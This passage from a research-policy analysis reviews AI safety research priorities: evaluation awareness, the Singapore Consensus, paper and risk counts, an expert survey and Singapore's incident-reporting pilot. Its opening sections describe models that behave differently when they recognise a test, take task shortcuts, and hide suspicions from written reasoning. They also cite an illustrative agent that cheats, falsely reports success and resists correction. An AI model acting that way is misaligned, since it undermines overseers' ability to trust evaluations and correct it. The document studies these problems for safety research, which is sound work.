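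The most direct way to tell which tests a model recognised is to read its written reasoning. If the model stops writing down its suspicions, testers would have to look for signs of recognition inside the model to correct their results, which is much harder. The decline in readable reasoning therefore makes evaluation awareness a bigger problem, even if models become no better at recognising tests.

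### Does recognition make models behave better?

The first assumption, that models behave well whenever they recognise a test, is the most doubtful, and the evidence on it is mixed.

The result closest to the illustration comes from a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This statement reduced Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

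These ratios can replace the first assumption. If recognition cuts misbehaviour to about a fifth, as it did for Fable 5.2, 1,000 tests with 90% recognition would show about 6 failures. With the much weaker effect in Fable 5.1, they would show about 19. Two models with the same recognition rate and the same failure rate in real use could therefore get different test results, with one looking three times safer. But the experiment covered only one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even in some runs without the extra line.

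OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared tests with similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. On this evidence, 1,000 tests could show more than 20 failures.

The agents' performance depended on what they thought the test was for, and telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Performance improved substantially when the researchers stated the correct purpose and fell when they stated a wrong one. The difference between the two was largest for the models that most often named a wrong purpose. For example, a model may mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

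A model can also behave harmfully while suspecting that it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written after one of the cybersecurity incidents in the summer of 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its real targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

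Anthropic has measured how often its models' awareness of being tested affects their choices, using tools that examine a model's internal workings to score transcripts of its automated audits. The scores connected this awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

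The illustration is therefore a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of what does. The correction for any particular model might be large, small or even in the other direction. Developers can measure it by comparing tests with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. This comparison needs records of how the model behaves after release, so developers need monitoring to interpret the earlier tests. For a new model, a developer has only records from its predecessors or from internal use, and the two Fable models show how quickly that evidence can go out of date.

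### One heading or several

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* spreads research on deception and unintended goals over five headings. Suppose an agent cheats on a task, reports that it succeeded and then resists correction. The cheating is reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted, and it comes under specification. The false report comes under truthfulness and honesty, a part of design. The agent's aims come under the study of goals in AI systems, a part of verification. The chapter on risk covers how dangerous such an agent could become, under loss-of-control assessment. The chapter on control covers whether it would let people correct it, under corrigibility.

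Some organisations already group this kind of work together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) puts standard tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits under one heading. In *Loss of Oversight* (UK AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as a single subject, oversight. Their report is based partly on 25 interviews with experts.

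The argument for a single heading is that results in one area affect the others. A researcher who studies honesty may find a training method that reduces false statements, without checking whether monitors still work on the resulting model. A tester may report less reward hacking because the model has become better at recognising tests. Under five headings, each can do good work while nobody looks at the combined effect, much as several OpenAI teams each handled one part of the sycophancy problem.

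The first argument for splitting the research is that the topics require different skills. Corrigibility research has been largely theoretical, honesty research needs ways to establish what a model treats as true, and reward hacking research needs people who understand training. A single programme would still have to divide the work among people with these different skills.

A shared heading could also lead readers to assume a shared cause where none exists. An agent can exploit a badly designed scoring rule without deceiving anyone, and a false report can be a mistake. For example, Hsu and Arnesen's experiment pointed to misunderstood instructions as the source of a difference between tests and real use, a problem that a specialist in test design could fix. A reader who expected deception might suspect strategy behind any such difference.

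How much harm dividing the subject does depends on whether these behaviours have a common source. If one unintended goal led a model to cheat, misreport its work and resist correction, research on that goal could help with all three, and dividing the subject would hide the connection. If the behaviours are separate flaws, dividing them does little harm. Researchers don't yet know which is the case. Both editions of the Consensus acknowledge that scientists largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's models have.

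The interactions matter whether or not the model has a hidden goal, since a training method can weaken a monitor in both cases. Keeping the specialist headings would be enough if each entry also listed the later checks that depend on it. For instance, the entry on reward hacking would include an instruction for developers to retest their monitors after any change to the rewards.

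## What gets attention, what gets ranked and what gets used

A funder choosing among the topics in the Singapore Consensus needs to know how much attention each already gets and what more money would achieve. The Consensus has little on either question. Other researchers have tried to answer them by counting papers and risks and by surveying experts.

### Counting papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that had at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six leading American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They give the total number of papers as 9,439, but this may count the safety papers twice, because their table lists 8,261 generative AI papers, and adding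 1,178 gives 9,439.

The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and testing, most of which happens before deployment. To find research on AI in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk. They divided credit for joint papers among the authors, so a paper counted as half a paper for OpenAI if two of its four authors worked there.

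| Area | Universities | Companies | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce, including hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

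Together, these areas made up about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety, so it doesn't mean that 4% of safety research deals with deployment. Many of the papers in that 4% aren't about safety either. For example, a paper on using language models to predict financial markets would presumably count under finance.

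The keywords don't separate early work from late work very cleanly. Reward hacking and sycophancy are both search terms for the behaviour row, but the Consensus treats them as specification problems in its chapter on development. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the testing papers by when the work took place. The models classified only about 15% to 35% of these papers as dealing substantively with AI after deployment, and left many unclassified.

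The behaviour row is still striking. In the more than five years to March 2025, the month before OpenAI released its sycophantic ChatGPT update, these eleven institutions published the equivalent of 22 papers in this area. Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Their search may have missed some, because it would overlook a study of emotional reliance, for example, unless the title or abstract also contained a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive".

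A count of papers also leaves out work that companies don't publish. For example, OpenAI's investigators were already looking for fraud and foreign influence among ChatGPT users. Strauss and colleagues think companies have financial reasons not to publish, because detailed records of how people use a product could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. The low count is therefore better evidence that outsiders know little about deployed AI than that companies ignore it.

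More grants alone wouldn't solve this problem, because outside researchers can't get the data they need. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

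### Counting risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, counted risks instead of papers. The March 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The researchers recorded, among other things, when each risk occurs, and 1,480 of the risks had enough detail for this kind of coding:

| When the risk occurs | Share |
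|---|---|
| After deployment | 62% |
| Before deployment | 13% |
| Both, or the document doesn't specify | 25% |

Strauss and colleagues think research concentrates too much on the period before deployment, while Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to later risks could hide dangers in development itself. These concerns are compatible because the two studies measure different things. If a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the database would record the harm as occurring after deployment. But a researcher who tries to prevent that harm by filtering the training data is working before deployment. Most risks could therefore occur after deployment even if most of the useful research took place before it.

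The last row is the closest measure of how many risks fit neither period, but it combines risks that span both periods with risks from documents that were vague about timing. The share that spans both could therefore be much smaller than 25%. It could also be larger, because a risk such as sycophancy begins in training but appears in use, and a coder might reasonably record only its appearance in use. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify a process in which developers release, monitor and retrain models in cycles.

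The database can't show which risks people neglect. It doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and Slattery and colleagues say the right balance between early and late risks depends on likelihood and severity. It also counts a risk many times if the risk appears in many documents.

Gaps in the documents are a little more informative. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI agents interacting, and the average document covers 8 of the database's 24 types of risk. But a topic can be missing from the documents even when many researchers work on it.

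### A list without an order

The conclusion of the 2026 Consensus reports that contributors strongly agree on the research priorities but don't all agree on how to rank them. Agreeing that a topic belongs on a list is fairly easy, because adding it doesn't remove anything else. But when a funder with a fixed budget adds a topic, less money is left for the others.

In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which ranks 105 technical topics using ratings from 53 of the 515 researchers invited. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien who led the data-filtering experiment.) The survey ran from December 2024 to early March 2025, before the first Consensus came out.

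Most of the invitations went to authors of important papers on the topics. About half of those who described their jobs worked in academia, and only one worked mainly for a government. Respondents chose the areas they knew and rated topics from 1 to 5 on two scales:

- *Importance:* whether solving the topic's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
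- *Tractability:* whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 topics that had too few ratings, which left 76:

| Rank | Topic | Promise | Ratings of importance / tractability | Nearest area of the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 3 / 4 | Risk assessment |
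| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 3 / 3 | Risk assessment |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 / 4 | Risk assessment |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 19.70 | 9 / 9 | Control |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 / 4 | Risk assessment |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 8.04 | 11 / 10 | Development or control |
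| 73 | Protecting models from extraction through their answers | 8.00 | 4 / 3 | Development |
| 74 | Why very large networks can generalise well | 6.67 | 3 / 3 | None |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 6.22 | 3 / 3 | None |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds solutions | 4.67 | 3 / 3 | None |

The exact positions mean very little. Only three people rated the topic in second place. If one of them had given it one point less on each scale, its score would have been 17.33 and it would have come fourteenth. Different people also rated different topics, so a topic could do well because its raters were generous. Many raters probably scored their own field, and the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether this affected the scores.

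The broader pattern is more reliable. Sixteen people rated research on finding hidden abilities in models, which came sixth, and they largely agreed. Methods for evaluating AI came fourteenth, with at least 14 ratings on each scale and little disagreement.

Six of the top ten topics fit best under risk assessment in the 2026 Consensus, three under development and one under control. The development topics are tests of several agents together, the security of such groups, and conflicts between values. None of the bottom ten is about assessment, and five are general theory about how neural networks learn, which has no heading in the Consensus.

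Resilience's absence from the top ten doesn't mean that experts think it is unimportant, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately concentrated on work on or close to the model and left out broader social measures. Similarly, 29 topics have no scores because they had too few ratings to rank, not because experts rated them low. They include everything the survey listed under fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

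### What a ranking depends on

The ranking also depends on the budget. Controlling access to models' weights tied for third in importance, with a score of 4.75, but came 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. A government that could spend far more might reasonably rank it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for security topics like this one.

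Averages also hide disagreement. Designing AI so that engineers can verify its behaviour came 45th, but it divided respondents more than any other topic. Some apparently thought it very promising and others nearly hopeless. A funder willing to take risks might prefer it to a topic that everyone rated as fairly good.

Comparing the ranking with the 2026 Consensus turns up some surprises:

| Topic in the survey | Rank out of 76 | Treatment in the 2026 Consensus |
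|---|---|---|
| Model organisms, or AI with planted faults | 22 | No entry |
| Checking and filtering training data, with related methods | 38 | More positive than in 2025 |
| Explainability | 40 | No entry |
| Targeted changes to a model, including unlearning | 67 | Unlearning is a priority for open-weight models |

The survey doesn't prove that the Consensus was wrong about any of these. The experiment that made filtering look much more effective came out after the survey closed, and open-weight models have become a more urgent problem since then. But 14 people rated model organisms, which is more than most topics got, and they thought the work was both important and achievable.

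A topic that isn't neglected can still be the best use of the next $10 million. Testing did very well in the survey, even though Strauss and colleagues found that it is one of the areas where companies concentrate. O'Brien and colleagues go further and call tests for dangerous abilities underfunded, but they didn't measure funding. They rely on the high scores and some written comments, including five from people who named a lack of money for top researchers as the main obstacle.

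### Sorting by type of risk

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts research by what could go wrong. It covers four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend), mistakes, and structural risks. It concentrates on technical work against misuse and misalignment. Three topics show how this differs from the 2026 Consensus:

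| Topic | Google DeepMind | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying dangerous abilities | Misuse | Risk assessment |
| Monitoring | Misuse and misalignment | Control and resilience |
| Amplified oversight | Misalignment | Control |

Google DeepMind puts the identification of dangerous abilities under misuse because a developer has to know which abilities to keep from malicious people. The Consensus puts it with other forms of measurement, which groups tests for hacking skill with tests for whether a model could escape control. The people who design these two kinds of test have a lot to learn from each other, but the people who act on the results may not, since one group would restrict users and the other would restrict the model.

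Google DeepMind and the 2026 Consensus both put monitoring in two places. Google DeepMind uses it against malicious people and against misaligned AI. The Consensus covers monitoring of users under resilience and monitoring of the AI system under control. Moving user monitoring to resilience brought the Consensus closer to a division by risk.

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Google DeepMind treats it mainly as a way to train a model well. The Consensus covers similar research as a way to supervise highly capable systems. The same technique could do both, but a researcher looking for training methods might not think to look in the Consensus's control section.

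Google DeepMind's scheme sorts by risk first and then roughly by stage. It recommends two lines of defence against misalignment: building a model with the right aims, and limiting the harm if that fails. This is close to the Consensus's distinction between development and control. The Consensus sorts by stage and adds an index by policy area.

Sorting by risk is probably better for a funder concerned about one risk. A funder concerned about biological weapons, for example, can see tests, access restrictions and monitoring as parts of one plan and ask which part is weakest. Sorting by risk works less well for methods that help against several risks, because separate research programmes for each risk may end up studying the same method.

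### Influence and resemblance

Ideas about AI safety circulate widely, so a policy that resembles the Consensus may not have come from it. Better evidence of its influence would be a funding call that cites the Consensus and supports a topic the funder had previously ignored.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites the Consensus, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend it to readers who are deciding which research to fund. At a panel in February 2026, the moderator questioning Teo named it as an example of Singapore's leadership in AI governance. These mentions show that people in the field know about the Consensus, but not that it has changed which research anyone funds. The unspecified offers of funding that Teo mentioned in May 2026 don't show this either.

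In *Strengthening global AI safety*, Singaporean officials said they hoped the first edition would guide countries' own research and encourage universities to take up advanced safety work. They also said that the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities, support the Consensus's goals for risk assessment. This doesn't show that the Consensus influenced the OECD, which could easily have developed the indicators for its own reasons.

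In October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an incident-reporting pilot to a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. He argued that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from the companies that develop them, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. According to AsiaOne, he wanted interested countries to start by agreeing on incident categories and what information to share. They could then test secure ways to exchange reports before considering anything larger.

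EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that participation would be voluntary and that countries could protect security and commercial secrets. The meeting's hosts said that talks between experts would follow, but they gave no timetable and didn't say whether other countries had accepted the pilot.

The proposal has a lot in common with the Consensus, which lists shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest and also uses aviation as its model. The same government proposed the pilot and organises the Consensus, so some influence is plausible.

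But Wong could have got the idea elsewhere. In September, he had endorsed an international call for control of advanced AI, which already asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. That same month, Teo said AI might need safety rules like those of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In EconoTimes' account, Wong justified the pilot by citing aviation and the gaps in developers' reporting, without mentioning the Consensus. The pilot resembles the Consensus, but we can only guess from this evidence whether the Consensus influenced it.

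### The limits its writers admit

The 2026 Consensus was written in English by contributors from only some parts of the world. It adds that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI and 3.7 billion don't use the internet, so much of the world's population has no part in the discussion.

The outside studies that could be used to check the Consensus's priorities draw on a narrower group than the Consensus, which has Chinese contributors. Strauss and colleagues included no Chinese companies or universities, and Slattery and colleagues left out documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them.

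A more serious limit is that better research may not be what AI safety lacks most. The 2026 Consensus says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies do so. It doesn't claim that scientific progress is the main bottleneck, and it predicts that some avoidable incidents will continue.

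Neither the paper counts nor the survey would reveal this problem. If a good filter exists and companies don't use it, there may be plenty of papers about filters and little reason to fund more. The survey's definition of importance assumed that someone would put the solutions into practice, so a topic could score highly even if nobody planned to use the results.

The writers ask governments for rules that would make AI developers more transparent and give researchers evidence. Strauss and colleagues want something similar for records of how people use AI. Wong's pilot could provide a little of this evidence without waiting for developers to publish it, because organisations that use AI would report failures themselves.
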